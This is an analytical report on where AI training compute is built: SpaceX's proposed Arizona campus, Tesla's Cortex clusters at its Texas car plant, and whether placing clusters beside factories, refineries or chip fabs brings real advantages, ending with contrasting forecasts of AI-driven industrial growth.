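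OpenAI and SB Energy say they will pay for the grid upgrades without passing the cost on to other customers. They also promise sealed cooling loops and $80 million in community grants. Residents spoke for more than three hours on 24 November about their worries over contaminated land, illness, water and noise. The county's lawyer told them that "nothing has been decided", which is true, but a county that has already agreed to an outline is in a weaker position to ask for more.

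### Colossus 3 in Arizona

SpaceX wants to build its next campus on 747 acres near Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed in Cochise County, about 80 miles east of Tucson. It has asked for up to 6 GW of power, nearly 20% of Arizona's supply. The county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December.

The project's published price of $50 billion probably leaves out the chips. At Epoch AI's typical $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, a working 6 GW data centre would cost around $180 billion. The land, buildings, electrical equipment and cooling alone would cost $50–60 billion.

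Local people first learned in early November that SpaceX was behind the plan for a data center in southern Arizona. A company called Tombstone Resources had filed the application on 30 October, and SpaceX presented the plan to nearly 300 people in a school on 4 November, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona*. SpaceX promised 1,000 permanent jobs, 20% lower property taxes, cheaper electricity, $3.6 billion of grid upgrades and $250 million in one-time sales tax for the county, but many in the audience heckled.

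Supporters of the Cochise County data centre have a serious argument, because the county has fewer jobs than in 2020 and its population peaked in 2011. One mother told a later meeting that young people have to drive to Tucson for work, according to KJZZ's *Dozens pack into Cochise County town hall event* (2026). A columnist observes in the Arizona Daily Star's *Elon Musk's Colossus 3 AI data center faces Cochise County vote* that data centres now have few supporters except in poorer places. Memphis and Pike County also fit that pattern.

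Opponents worry most about water, because large dairy farms have already drawn down the groundwater. SpaceX says dry cooling would limit the campus's water use to 10 acre-feet (about 3.3 million gallons) a year, for drinking, maintenance and cleaning. The power plants that supply the campus might use much more. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, points out that a single 1 GW gas plant running continuously withdraws 3.6 to 6.8 million gallons a day, more than the campus would pump in a year. Some of that water returns to its source, and the plants could be far from Willcox.

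Nobody outside SpaceX knows where the 6 GW for its Cochise County campus would come from. The site is next to a coal power station, but that plant produces only about a tenth of the power needed and isn't expected to supply any. Arizona Daily Star's *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* reports that SpaceX has told state regulators it won't build a gas-fired plant. But KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026) reports that the campus would rely on gas turbines until the local utility could supply it. Both could be true if SpaceX rents turbines, as it did in Memphis, but Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) found no confirmation from the company.

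On 19 November Mayes asked the county to postpone the vote until the state could confirm it was ready for the project. The three county supervisors refused on 1 December, according to KJZZ's *Cochise County supervisors reject AG Mayes' request* (2026). They argued that SpaceX shouldn't have to pay for state and federal studies before it knows whether the county will approve the project, and they accused Mayes of seeking political favour. A day later the county's planning staff recommended approval, with conditions on power supply, water, wildlife and fire safety. Opponents had sent in nearly 2,700 pages of comments and supporters 216, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX's $50B AI data center near Willcox*. County rules allow but don't require "major public opposition" to count as a reason for refusal.

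The supervisors have a point about the order of the studies, but Mayes' other demand is harder to object to. FOX 10 Phoenix's *AG Kris Mayes demands written promises from SpaceX over Willcox data* reports that at her town hall on 3 December, she called for SpaceX to put all its promises in a legally enforceable document. Doing so would be little burden to the company if it intends to keep them.

Approval on 9 December would cover only the use of the land. The losing side is likely to appeal to the supervisors, and the state utility regulator would still have to approve the electricity contracts. SpaceX hopes to start building next spring.

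### Why so much of it is in America

The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, it had about 75% of the total performance in early 2025, and China had 15%. Of the 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks, 15 are in Texas, seven in Ohio and seven in Virginia. Epoch AI's coverage is better in the United States than elsewhere, which somewhat inflates the American count.

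The size of a country's grid is one factor in where companies build. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. Countries with smaller grids can still host a few large sites. The largest that Epoch AI lists outside the United States are two campuses in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 and 422 MW of IT power.

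The largest plans outside America and China are in the Gulf. Half of the 10 GW that OpenAI and its partners have planned under the Stargate name is under construction in the United Arab Emirates, according to Gulf News. That 5 GW is a target for now. The Emirates have gas, capital and a government that can approve a site quickly, but the chips are American, so the US government has a say in how many go there.

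China has plenty of power, but not in its big eastern cities, where electricity is expensive and energy use is limited. A national policy called "East Data, West Computing" therefore aims to move data storage and processing to less-developed inland regions, according to China Daily's *Hohhot's role key in 'East Data, West Computing' strategy* (2026). An article on Magzter cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, roughly three times what all the world's data centres are expected to need then.

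Inner Mongolia is one of the policy's eight national computing hubs. China Daily reports that it has over half of the country's wind resources and the lowest electricity rates. Its capital, Hohhot, has an average temperature of 7°C, and outside air can cool a data centre there on more than 200 days a year, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. The city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, with planned investment of over 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). People from Beijing visit Ulanqab on weekends, so it is close enough to Beijing for inference as well as training.

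Despite all this power, the region has no very large clusters. In May 2026 its AI computing capacity totaled 297,000 petaFLOP/s, according to China Daily. That equals about 300,000 H100s, a fifth of Colossus 2, if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and half as many if it refers to 8-bit. Huawei's campus at Horinger took 34 months from land clearing to reach 170 MW, and Epoch AI cites a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. Chinese developers seem to lack the chips to use the available power, whereas American developers are short of power.

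## Why does Tesla train its models at a car factory?

Tesla trains its AI models on two clusters, Cortex 1 and Cortex 2, at Gigafactory Texas, its car plant and headquarters near Austin. This is the fullest known case of industrial co-location, the practice of putting training compute on or beside an industrial production site. Tesla put its chips on a campus it already had, whereas most of the companies in the last section built where they found power.

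### Two years of growth

In June 2024 Musk wrote on X that Tesla was sizing the site for about 130 MW of power and cooling that year, and for more than 500 MW over the next 18 months or so. That August he posted a video from inside the half-built cluster. Teslarati (2024), a news site that follows his companies, reported that he expected it to hold about 100,000 H100 and H200 chips. (The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed.)

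According to Data Center Dynamics, Tesla had 50,000 H100s running in the last quarter of 2024, half the number Musk had mentioned that year. The project was reportedly late, and Musk had fired the construction manager in April. Tesla's *Q3 2025 Update* (2025) gives a total of 81,000 H100 equivalents, and its *Q4 and FY 2025 Update* (2026) gives more than 100,000, so Tesla reached Musk's number around the end of 2025.

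By then Tesla was building Cortex 2 on the same campus. It started training there in spring 2026.

| End of quarter | Cortex 1 | Cortex 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 50,000 H100s | – |
| Q3 2025 | 81,000 H100e | – |
| Q4 2025 | over 100,000 H100e | under construction |
| Q1 2026 | over 100,000 H100e | over 130,000 H100e, some of it still expected |
| Q2 2026 | over 90 MW | over 115 MW |
| Q3 2026 | over 105 MW | over 120 MW |

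Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) lists Cortex 2 as in "early ramp", and according to a note under the table, the 130,000 figure includes expected capacity. The combined 230,000 H100e for spring 2026 is therefore what Tesla expected to have soon, and the number of chips running in April may have been much lower.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) switched to megawatts for both clusters and reported that, by this measure, on-site compute in Texas more than doubled in the first half of the year. Tesla doesn't define the megawatt figures, but they appear to measure IT power. If Cortex 2 uses Blackwell GPUs, its 130,000 H100e would equal 52,000 GPUs. At 2.2 kW each, those would need 114 MW, almost exactly the figure Tesla gave three months later.

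Cortex 1's listed power matches its chip count less closely. A hundred thousand H100s would need 127 to 145 MW of IT power, but Tesla listed only "more than" 90 MW in July and 105 MW in October. Probably either some of the later chips are newer and more efficient than the H100, or Tesla leaves some of the surrounding equipment out of its power figures.

*特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reported the October figures from Tesla's third-quarter results. They add up to more than 225 MW, or roughly 240,000 H100e, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now. The site is still large compared with Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei in China, which had a little over half as much in January.

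### The plan for 400 MW

By Musk's projection, Tesla should have reached 500 MW around the end of 2025. It had about 100 MW at that time, or 120 to 140 MW with cooling, roughly a quarter of his projection.

Tesla now plans to reach 400 MW by the end of 2026, according to 苏. If that means IT power, the site would need 480 to 560 MW with cooling, and Tesla would meet Musk's plan about a year late. But Tesla's listed capacity grew by only 20 MW between July and October, and it would have to grow by another 175 MW in the last quarter.

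The budget looks tight too. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 175 MW would cost about $6.7 billion. Tesla expects to make about $20 billion of capital investments in 2026 and had made $13 billion by the end of September. The remaining $7 billion also has to cover everything else, including the robot, battery and solar factories. Reaching 400 MW by New Year looks unlikely unless Tesla has already paid for many of the chips or a large block starts up all at once, as happened at Colossus 2.

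Some press figures for the site are higher than Tesla's own. In April, Basenor, a Tesla accessories shop with a blog, reported that Cortex 2's 250 MW first phase was active (Basenor's *Tesla Cortex 2 AI Cluster Is Live and Running Workloads* (2026)). Three months later, Tesla listed the whole cluster at just over 115 MW. The 250 MW was probably the planned size of the phase.

Basenor's *Tesla's Texas AI Compute Is Tripling* (2026) describes the 400 MW target as 60% above the June level and 220% above the level at the end of 2025. Those percentages imply 250 MW in June and 125 MW the previous December. They may be estimates from a bar chart in Tesla's update, which has no numbers on its bars. Tesla's figure of "more than 205 MW" for June doesn't strictly rule out 250 MW, but the October total of "more than 225 MW" makes 250 MW in June hard to believe.

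### What Cortex trains

The main product is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches. Tesla's robotaxis in several cities run on related software without a human driver. Tesla describes FSD as an "end-to-end foundation model", meaning that one neural network decides how to drive from camera images, without engineers writing separate rules for lanes, signs and pedestrians.

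Tesla trains its models mostly on video from its cars. It says its fleet can collect the equivalent of more than 500 years of continuous driving every day, which is about 130 million miles at the 30 miles per hour Tesla assumes. No cluster could train on all of it, and most of it would be uneventful, so a large part of the work is finding the rare clips worth learning from.

More chips have let Tesla use more of this video. Tesla credited Cortex with helping to produce version 13 of FSD, which used 4.2 times as much data as the previous version and higher-resolution video. For version 14.3, in April 2026, it improved the reinforcement learning stage to help the software handle unusual situations better.

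The other product is Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla says Cortex 2 supports both the cars and the robots. In January 2025 Musk estimated that Optimus would need at least ten times as much training as the car before it could do the full range of useful jobs.

Optimus also lacks the car's main advantage, a large existing fleet to learn from, as Musk told investors on a call in October 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*). Tesla therefore plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks and learn from the results. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI software, said on the same call that the robots first learn from human demonstrations and then practise by themselves, in simulation and in the real world (苏). The simulated practice needs computing power in addition to what training uses.

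Tesla has a big advantage over chatbot developers because its cars and robots run the finished model on their own chips. Tesla doesn't need Cortex to serve customers, so nearly all of the cluster's capacity can go to training, experiments and simulation.

### Cooling, power and batteries

Tesla says little in its shareholder updates about how it cools or powers the clusters. If the 225 MW is IT power, the site needs roughly 270 to 315 MW at full load. The H100 servers in Cortex 1 could be air-cooled, but racks of the densest Blackwell chips need liquid cooling. Either way, the heat has to go into the Texas air, which makes cooling harder in August.

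The updates don't give the number or purpose of the batteries at the clusters either, but Tesla's Megapacks would probably be most useful there for smoothing the swings in power use during training. Those swings would be about 28 MW for 50,000 H100s working together.

Batteries could also lower the electricity bill by powering the site during the summer peaks that set its transmission charges. They could keep the clusters running if the grid operator cut the site's power in an emergency.

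Running a 300 MW site on batteries for four hours would take 1.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage, which is small by Tesla's standards. The company plans to make 50 GWh of batteries a year at its new Megapack factory near Houston. However, Musk says Tesla has sold nearly all of its Megapack output for 2027, so using some of the batteries itself would leave it fewer to sell.

### Why Austin?

Tesla hasn't explained in any of these updates why it chose a factory over, say, a site beside a gas field. Musk came closest, but he told investors only where the chips are and what they are for. In 2024 he described Cortex as "being built at Tesla HQ in Austin to solve real-world AI", and in January 2025 he talked about investing in training infrastructure "out of our Texas headquarters".

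Tesla says it adds computing capacity when the backlog of training jobs gets too long or when it expects its engineers to need more. It also argues in general terms that doing more of the work itself lets it find bottlenecks and improve its technology faster. That is a reason to own a cluster, but it doesn't explain why Tesla put the cluster at a car factory.

Observers have filled the gap with reasons of their own, and these don't all hold up equally well.

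The most plausible reason is that Tesla already owned a large industrial campus with roads, security and a grid connection, so it didn't have to buy land or win over a new county. But it's hard to see the benefit in the construction record. Tesla had 50,000 chips running in the last quarter of 2024, and the project was reportedly late. xAI had 100,000 running in September 2024 in a factory building it had only just taken over, though it also used gas turbines that had no air permits, which makes the comparison less fair to Tesla. The existing grid connection may also have helped only at first. A factory's connection might have room for the first 50 or 100 MW, but probably not for 400 MW on top of the car lines. The plant's spare capacity isn't public.

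**Tesla's own batteries.** Tesla makes its Megapack batteries in California, Shanghai and now near Houston, but not at Gigafactory Texas, so it has to ship them to Cortex like any other equipment. They help a cluster at any site, and xAI used them in Memphis.

The need for engineers on site does little to explain the choice of a car factory. Technicians have to be near the chips to replace broken parts, but any data centre can hire technicians. The people who design the models send their jobs over a network, as Anthropic's do with clusters in Indiana and Memphis. Much of Tesla's robot work wasn't in Texas. According to VectorShift, a service that summarises earnings calls, Optimus prototypes were walking around Tesla's offices in Palo Alto, California, in 2025.

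Tesla's new robot factory at Gigafactory Texas might eventually become a better reason to train models there, but it can't explain the original decision. The first robots to supply training data come from Fremont, California, where Tesla began making Optimus on a high-volume line in the third quarter of 2026, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Tesla is building a much larger factory in Texas, with a long-term target of 10 million robots a year. Teslarati reports that its steel frame is nearly complete, based on drone footage by Joe Tegtmeyer. Tesla confirms only that the factory is under construction.

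Even a finished robot factory wouldn't gain much from having the cluster next to it, because the data is easy to send. If 20,000 robots each sent 25 megabits of video per second around the clock, the total would be 500 gigabits per second, less than half a percent of the capacity of WhiteFiber's 52-mile fibre link. Being near the factory helps even less with video from the cars, which record it on roads all over the world. Building some of the cars in Austin doesn't get their video there any sooner.

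Tesla's earlier choice of site is also evidence against the idea that training belongs at a car plant. Before Cortex, Tesla developed Dojo, a supercomputer with its own D1 chips, to train the same driving software, and put it in California, away from the Texas factory. Tesla is now working on a successor, Dojo 3, which it hopes will lower the cost of training, but it hasn't said where it will put the machines.

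The remaining explanation is fairly ordinary. Tesla decided to own its chips, and its headquarters campus had room for them. Owning a cluster is much cheaper than renting one, at least at 2026 prices. Renting 240,000 H100e would cost about $9.5 billion a year at the $4.50 per H100e-hour that Google appears to be paying SpaceX. By Epoch AI's cost model, Tesla could build 225 MW for about $8.6 billion and keep it for several years. The available space may have been reason enough to build there, because a few hundred megawatts is much easier to fit on an existing industrial site than a gigawatt.

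That could change if Tesla and SpaceX merge, because the merged company could choose for each job whether to train in Austin or in Memphis. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to invest about $2 billion in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Musk has called a merger "a good idea", though he says nobody should assume it will happen.

### How large a model could Tesla train?

Tesla had about 230,000 H100e in spring 2026, if all the expected chips had arrived, while the largest site in the world was approaching a million. A training run on all of Tesla's chips would still be among the largest known. Over 90 days at 35% utilisation, it would use 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4 and about 60 times the estimate for GPT-4. This assumes that Cortex 1 and Cortex 2 can work together, which Tesla hasn't confirmed. Cortex 2 alone could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

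There is no sign that Tesla has done a run of that size, and it may not need one. The finished model has to fit on a computer inside a car and react to the road many times a second, which limits the number of weights. Tesla hasn't published the size of its model. If it has 10 billion weights, then by the rule of thumb for text models, training it would take 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which both clusters together could do in a little over a minute. A driving model learns from video and probably needs far more data per weight, but even with a thousand times as much, the run would take 21 hours.

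One way this calculation can go wrong is that Tesla could train a much larger model in Austin, where the limits of the car's computer don't apply, and use it to teach a small one. This technique is called distillation, and Tesla already does something similar between generations of car computer. In 2026 it distilled the driving behaviour of version 14, written for its newer AI4 computer, into a lighter version for cars with the older AI3.

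Car computers are also getting better. Tesla aims to give its next chip, AI5, ten times the raw computing power of AI4 and nine times the memory. By the same rule of thumb, a model with nine times as many weights needs 81 times the training compute. On the generous assumption about data, the training run would go from 21 hours to 71 days. So driving models, which are small for Cortex today, might fill both clusters within a few years. Training for Optimus could fill them sooner if Musk's tenfold estimate is right.

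Tesla says it expands its clusters when the backlog gets too long, which suggests that its engineers currently share them among many jobs. A company preparing for one giant run would worry more about how many chips it could connect in a single block than about the length of the queue.

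## What reasons are there for putting training compute beside other industry?

Tesla has never explained why it put its clusters at a car plant, and the most likely reason is that the campus had room. Other companies and some forecasters have given fuller reasons for putting chips next to factories. One way to test each reason is to imagine the cluster 500 km from the factory, with the same owner and a fibre link between the two sites. If the owner would lose little, the reason supports owning both a factory and a cluster, but not putting them next to each other.

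### Power, land and water

Reliance Industries, an Indian oil, telecoms and retail group, runs the world's largest oil refinery at Jamnagar, on the coast of Gujarat. It is also building clean-energy equipment factories there in a 5,000-acre complex, according to Indian Chemical News. HDFC Sky (2026) reports that the first gigawatt-scale solar panel line is running. A battery factory should start up in 2026 with a capacity of 40 GWh a year and later expand to 120 GWh, according to DeshGujarat's *Reliance to Scale Jamnagar Battery Gigafactory Capacity to 120 GWh* (2026).

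Reliance wants AI data centres at Jamnagar too. In Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 29 August 2025* (2025), the chairman, Mukesh Ambani, tells shareholders that work has begun on gigawatt-scale buildings for training and inference. Ten months later, Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026) describes a much smaller first step of 120 MW by the end of 2026, with room for more than 200,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). At about 2.2 kW per Blackwell GPU, 120 MW would power about 55,000 of them, or only 136,000 H100e. Reliance counts "on an AI-inference basis", which seems to raise its numbers by about half. Its first batch of chips, stated as more than 75,000 H100e, is probably closer to 50,000.

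The Jamnagar factories will make solar panels, but the cluster's electricity will come from Reliance's solar farms in Kutch, a district across a wide gulf, where the panels will be installed. Since that power has to reach Jamnagar over transmission lines, Reliance could run the lines to a cluster somewhere else instead.

Meta has agreed to lease space in a separate 168 MW data centre that Reliance will build at Jamnagar within two years. The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026) quotes a joint statement that lists the site's advantages as delivery capability, renewable energy, water, nearby landing points for undersea cables, and the fibre network of Reliance's telecoms company. The list doesn't mention the factories, and the refinery may really help only with water, because the data centre will use desalinated seawater for cooling and the refinery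 already depends on desalination. "Delivery capability" may partly mean that Reliance has thousands of people nearby who know how to build large industrial plants.

A second Indian example, at an earlier stage, is in the Anakapalli district of Andhra Pradesh. The renewable-energy company ReNew has announced a 1 GW data centre there and is also building a factory for silicon solar wafers, though the two may not share a site. Financial Express' *ReNew to invest Rs 80,000 crore in Andhra* (2026) puts the data centre's cost at 67,000 crore rupees, or about $7 billion. In Epoch AI's model, everything except servers and networking costs $12 billion per gigawatt, so ReNew's budget can't include the chips.

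Closeness clearly matters when a factory and a cluster use the same private power station. In Ulsan, South Korea, the conglomerate SK Group and Amazon are building a data centre of about 100 MW in an industrial zone where an SK company runs a gas-fired plant. If the chips were 500 km away, the power would have to go through the public grid, which usually involves a wait. Closeness matters for the same reason when a factory has a large grid connection that it doesn't fully use.

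A working smelter or refinery rarely has much spare power, though. A smelter needs nearly constant power all year, and so does a cluster, so neither leaves much for the other to use. The cluster earns far more from the same electricity. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so at $3,000 a tonne a smelter earns roughly $210 per MWh, before paying for its raw material. An H100 that rents for $2.40 an hour earns about $1,650 per MWh. An owner without enough power for both would do better to shut the smelter, which helps explain why AI companies look for closed plants.

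### Compute for the factory's own work

In October 2025 NVIDIA announced that three South Korean groups would each build a large GPU cluster, which it calls an "AI factory". Samsung and SK planned more than 50,000 GPUs each, and the carmaker Hyundai planned 50,000. If these are all Blackwell chips, each cluster would have at least 125,000 H100e and need about 110 MW of IT power, around half of what Tesla has in Texas. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says that every manufacturer will eventually need two factories, one for its products and one for the AI that goes into them. NVIDIA sells the equipment for the second, so he has a financial interest in the idea.

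Samsung wants to use its GPUs throughout chip production, from design to quality control. Hyundai wants to train models for cars, robots and its own assembly lines. SK's first phase is due in late 2027. The October announcements didn't place any of the three clusters at a particular factory. In February 2026 Hyundai chose Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed coast, for a data centre of about the announced size, and it also plans to build a robot factory and solar farms there. That would be the closest match to Tesla's arrangement in Austin. But cheap land and solar power would suit a data centre even without a robot factory nearby.

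The computing that industry needs can be done far from the factory. Engineers simulate a production line from a computer model, which they can send anywhere. Video from even 20,000 robots takes up a very small part of a modern fibre link. Chip design needs surprisingly few GPUs. One of its heaviest jobs is to calculate the pattern on a photomask, the stencil through which light prints a circuit on silicon. NVIDIA said in 2023 that 500 of its DGX H100 servers could do mask calculations that had needed 40,000 ordinary servers. Those 500 servers contain 4,000 GPUs and use about 5 MW, and their output is a file that can be sent over a network.

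Controlling machines in real time can require compute nearby. If a robot arm has to react within a few milliseconds, its model should run in the robot or in the building, which also lets the factory keep working if an outside cable is cut. But this is inference, not training, and a few racks would usually be enough. Slower control can be done from further away. A signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 500 km through fibre and back, which would make little difference to a robot that gets new instructions ten times a second.

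Manufacturers also worry about secrets. A chip maker may not want its production data to leave its own network, which is a good reason to own the cluster or at least control access to it. The cluster could be at another of its sites, connected by a private line.

### Building the cluster's hardware next door

A company could also make the servers, cooling equipment or chips for a cluster on the same land.

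SoftBank bought a former car plant at Lordstown, Ohio, from the electronics maker Foxconn in 2025, and the two companies planned to make data-centre equipment there. That September, OpenAI named Lordstown as one of its Stargate sites. It said SoftBank had started work there on a first data centre of a new design, and that this site and another in Texas could together reach 1.5 GW by about March 2027.

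A test data centre is useful beside the factory that makes its equipment, because engineers can install a new cooling unit and, if it fails, walk back with the broken part. Once the design works, most of this advantage disappears. Most of the hardware in American clusters is already shipped from overseas, and trucking it across the country costs almost nothing compared with the chips. The first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 would fill about 1,500 racks of 72, or perhaps 150 trucks at ten racks each.

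The Adani Group and the American manufacturer Jabil plan a joint venture in India to make racks, servers and cooling systems for data centres that would use several gigawatts. The agreement is non-binding, according to Republic World's *Adani Enterprises, Jabil Sign MoU For 50:50 Data Centre Hardware Joint Venture* (2026). The venture would sell in India and abroad, so most of its customers couldn't be nearby.

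### Terafab and the fast loop

Elon Musk has made an ambitious argument for putting facilities close together, though it concerns chips more than clusters. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a chip factory for Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the factory would be at Gigafactory Texas and put design, production, memory, packaging and testing under one roof.

Different companies, often in different countries, normally design a chip, make the masks, print the circuits on silicon wafers, supply the memory and test the result. A mistake found in testing has to be reported back to the company that can fix it. Musk thinks doing everything in one building will create "an incredibly fast recursive loop for improving the chip design" (quoted in Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*). Technicians could test a chip, correct the mask and print a new version without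 waiting for another company.

The plan then split between two sites. In May, SpaceX filed papers for a site in Grimes County, about 100 miles east of the car factory, with $55 billion of initial spending and up to $119 billion if it builds later phases (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). A smaller development plant stayed in Austin. Tom's Hardware quotes an observer who films the Austin site and calls it the first part of the overall chip programme.

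Terafab's size probably explains the move to Grimes County. According to *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026), its floor space should exceed 100 million square feet, ten times that of Gigafactory Texas. On a single floor it would cover about 2,300 acres, nearly all of Tesla's 2,500-acre campus. The Grimes County site also has water from a reservoir that once cooled a coal-fired power station.

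The first phase has begun but is still a small part of the whole. In *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the Office of the Texas Governor puts it at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs. Construction started in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). In a post on X on 3 December, Tesla said it expected a first test chip from the Austin plant around June 2027, volume production in late 2028, and a million wafers a month some time after 2032.

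Putting all of Musk's loop in one building would save a useful but modest amount of time. Making an advanced chip takes around three months, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps, many of them more than once. Flying wafers between two continents takes a day or two. If each of five handovers between sites took two days, a single building would save ten days out of a hundred or so. Queues cause longer waits, since an outside factory has other customers and a test laboratory has its own schedule. A company that owns every step can put its own work first, even if the steps happen at different sites.

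Musk's account supports this reading. UDN's *馬斯克開金口 Terafab明年6月試產首顆測試晶片* reports that he said in November that established chip makers have good reason to avoid risk because they have spent so much on their plants, whereas his companies will take risks and try new versions quickly. He called this a hypothesis that his companies still have to prove. The hypothesis is mostly about who runs the factory. He has denied that the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC will take the factory over, though Origo reports that he didn't rule out leasing TSMC part of the building.

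Moving volume production 100 miles away suggests that only the development work has to be close together. Even that work doesn't need a training cluster on site. The governor's announcement describes a chip plant and doesn't mention a cluster, and the chips are meant for robots, cars and data centres in orbit.

There are also good reasons to doubt the larger plan. Electrek's *Tesla, SpaceX confirm ‘Terafab’ chip fab site* reports that SpaceX's share-sale filing in May called Terafab a "general framework" without binding commitments. Samsung is already making Tesla's next car chip and has a $16.5 billion contract for the one after that. The target of one terawatt of computing a year is about 64 times the combined IT power of all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database.

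### Waste heat

A cluster produces a lot of waste heat that factories could use. Heat is harder to move over long distances than data because the owner has to pump hot water through insulated pipes, so the factory needs to be within a few kilometres of the cluster.

Waste heat from servers is too cool for many industrial processes. Air leaves a server at roughly 35 to 45°C. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks can run on cooling water that enters at up to 45°C, so the water might leave at about 55°C. A car plant bakes paint at around 150°C, a refinery heats crude oil to about 350°C, and aluminium smelting takes place at about 960°C. Most heavy industry also has more lukewarm water than it can use.

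If a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 145 MW of IT power and its cooling water warms by 10°C, the site has to move 3.5 tonnes of water every second. Older district-heating networks need water at about 85°C. A heat pump can raise the temperature, and at a realistic efficiency it would use one unit of electricity for every three units of waste heat. That would add about 48 MW, or a third, to the cluster's demand, at a time when companies are struggling to get power at all.

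Selling the heat would also bring in little money. If the cluster runs at 70% of full power on average, it gives off about 890,000 MWh of heat a year. The same amount of energy from natural gas, at $4 per million British thermal units, would cost about $12 million. The cluster could earn $2.1 billion a year, so selling all its heat would be worth as much as switching it on two days earlier. In Europe, where gas can cost several times as much, it might be worth switching on about a week earlier.

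Some data centres supply their waste heat anyway. Meta's site in Odense, Denmark, was designed to send the local heating network 100,000 MWh a year, enough for 6,900 homes. At that ratio, the cluster above could heat about 60,000 homes, although they wouldn't need most of the heat in summer. Low temperatures suit some industries better. In 2021 the Norwegian data-centre company Green Mountain agreed to supply warm water to a trout farm at Rjukan. Jamnagar might be a good place to try this too, because some desalination plants distil seawater at about 70°C.

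If a cluster makes its own power, its generators release more useful heat than its computers do. Gas turbines that supply 174 MW at 35% efficiency also release about 320 MW of heat, most of it in exhaust at around 500°C, which is hot enough to make steam for a refinery or a paper mill. Factories have paired turbines with steam boilers for decades. A cluster could use the electricity while a neighboring factory used the steam, and this seems to be the best physical argument for industrial co-location. It would suit a permanent gas plant better than rented turbines, because the boilers and pipes take time to build and many years to pay for themselves.

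### Jobs, taxes and national policy

Data centres create many construction jobs and few permanent ones. OpenAI's Ohio campus should have about 310 permanent jobs per gigawatt, and SpaceX has promised about 170 per gigawatt in Arizona. A county that wants more permanent jobs might welcome a cluster that came with a factory.

Terafab is an example of the public incentives a factory can get. Texas offered a grant of $30 million, or $10,000 for each promised job. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) puts the state tax break at $1.66 billion, about $550,000 per job in the first phase. Grimes County waived all its property tax in return for $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years, $710 million in total. The annual payment is about 0.12% of the cost of the first phase.

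The companies behind Terafab told local school districts that they would probably leave Texas unless their school taxes were limited, and Hong quotes applications that name Arizona as an alternative. Companies seeking tax breaks have reason to exaggerate how easily they could move, but if the threat is even partly true, the plant doesn't need to be within driving distance of the Austin laboratory, Tesla's cars or its training chips.

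National governments have a different reason, which is to avoid depending on other countries. Reliance calls Jamnagar part of India's "sovereign AI backbone", and Ambani told shareholders that self-sufficiency in energy and AI should be a national mission. India has also given data centres a tax holiday until 2047, according to Republic World. These policies give a company a reason to build in India, but not to put its factories and clusters in the same place. A solar factory in Gujarat and a cluster in Tamil Nadu would serve the goal just as well.

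A government could create a legal reason to put a cluster beside other industry, for example by offering quick permits only if the cluster's owner also builds a factory nearby. Texas hasn't done this for Terafab, whose tax breaks are for a chip plant.

### Factories that build more compute

Some forecasters expect a much stronger link in the future. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought assume AI that can do all the thinking work in the economy. In their scenario, the AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and make more robots, along with the factories, power plants and chips that robots need. They estimate that such a system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology, and that it would speed up as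 it improved.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same year, describes a similar course of events and gives dates. In it, AI systems design robots, companies convert car factories to make them, and governments set up special economic zones where the usual rules don't slow construction.

If this happened, factories and compute would certainly belong to the same system. It is less clear whether they would share a site, since robots, chips and power equipment can all be shipped, as they are now. In *AI 2027*, the zones bring industry together through lighter regulation and easier permits, rather than because companies need to be near each other. Closeness would help robots that move between jobs, since a machine that finished one hall could start on the next without being trucked there, but human builders already have the same convenience.

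Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and new systems need real-world testing before anyone trusts them with important work. Forethought would reply that an economy run by AI would have far more labour to spend on removing these obstacles.

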